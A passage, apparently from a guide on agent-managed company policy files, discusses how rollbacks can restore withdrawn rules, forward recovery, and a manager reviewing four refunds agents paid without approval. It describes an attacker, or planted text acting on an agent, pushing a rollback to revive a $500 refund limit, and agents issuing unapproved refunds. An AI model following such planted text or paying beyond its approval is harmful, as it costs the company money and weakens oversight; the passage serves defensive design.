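The greatest danger of a rollback is that it can restore a rule the company deliberately withdrew. Suppose version 38 allowed automatic refunds up to $500 during a holiday sale, and version 39 ended this. Someone who wants the higher limit back can get it without editing the file, by reporting a fault in version 41 and suggesting a return to version 38, "the last version that worked". Because every line in version 38 was once approved, the restoration looks legitimate in the log. Planted text could also lead an agent to make the same suggestion.

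The company should therefore treat restored text as a new edit that needs its own approval. The approver should see a comparison with the current version, including any rules the rollback would bring back. If the company kept a list of withdrawn rules outside the file, the harness could flag version 38 automatically. Marks such as "known good" should expire when the policy changes.

An attacker could also use rollback to destroy legitimate work by triggering false alarms that make the company repeatedly discard a day's edits. Selective undo limits the loss, and a log of past rollbacks would show the pattern.

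### When repairing forward is better

Sometimes the best repair is to finish the interrupted task. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery, in which the system returns to a saved point and completes the missing steps. They suggest it for tasks such as paying interest on every account at a bank. If the program stops halfway, it makes more sense to pay the remaining customers than to take the interest back from the first half.

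Forward recovery works only if each step eventually succeeds. An agent's steps often don't, and Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which retrying without changes repeated the same errors. The prompt, the tools or the task should change before the agent tries again.

For shared instructions, repairing forward means writing a corrected version instead of returning to an old one. This is better than rolling back when the old version is also faulty, when the law or the business has changed since, or when people outside the company have relied on the new text. If D had emailed 500 customers to promise automatic refunds up to $500, restoring the $50 limit at once would break that promise. The company might do better to honour the offer until the end of the week, with a person watching the payments, and then change the rule.

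Rolling back is still safer when nobody yet knows how much bad text there is, and a company can combine the two approaches, as version 44 does.

### The four refunds

An unapproved refund may still be correct, so at the seventh step a person reviews these payments, as version 41 required. Suppose the payment provider passes refunds to the bank at noon and the finance manager finds the following.

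| Refund | What the manager finds | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| $120, agent A | The goods arrived broken | Approves the refund |
| $200, agent A | The customer was owed only $150 | Approves $150 and, with the customer's agreement, adds $50 to the next bill |
| $310, agent A | The customer never returned the goods | Cancels the payment before noon |
| $90, agent C | No refund was due, but C had confirmed it in writing and the customer has bought a replacement | Lets it stand |

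Of the $720, customers were owed $270, and the company gets back $360 once the customer pays the extra $50, so it loses $90. It could ask for that money too, but the customer acted in good faith on a written promise, and the argument would probably cost more than $90.

The $310 is recoverable only because staff held outgoing payments at 11:00. If they had first discussed which version to restore, the payment might have gone out at noon.

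The manager approves the $120 refund at 11:50, and the harness logs the approval as a new entry with that time. The original payment record still has "none" in its approval field, because nobody had approved the refund when A paid it.
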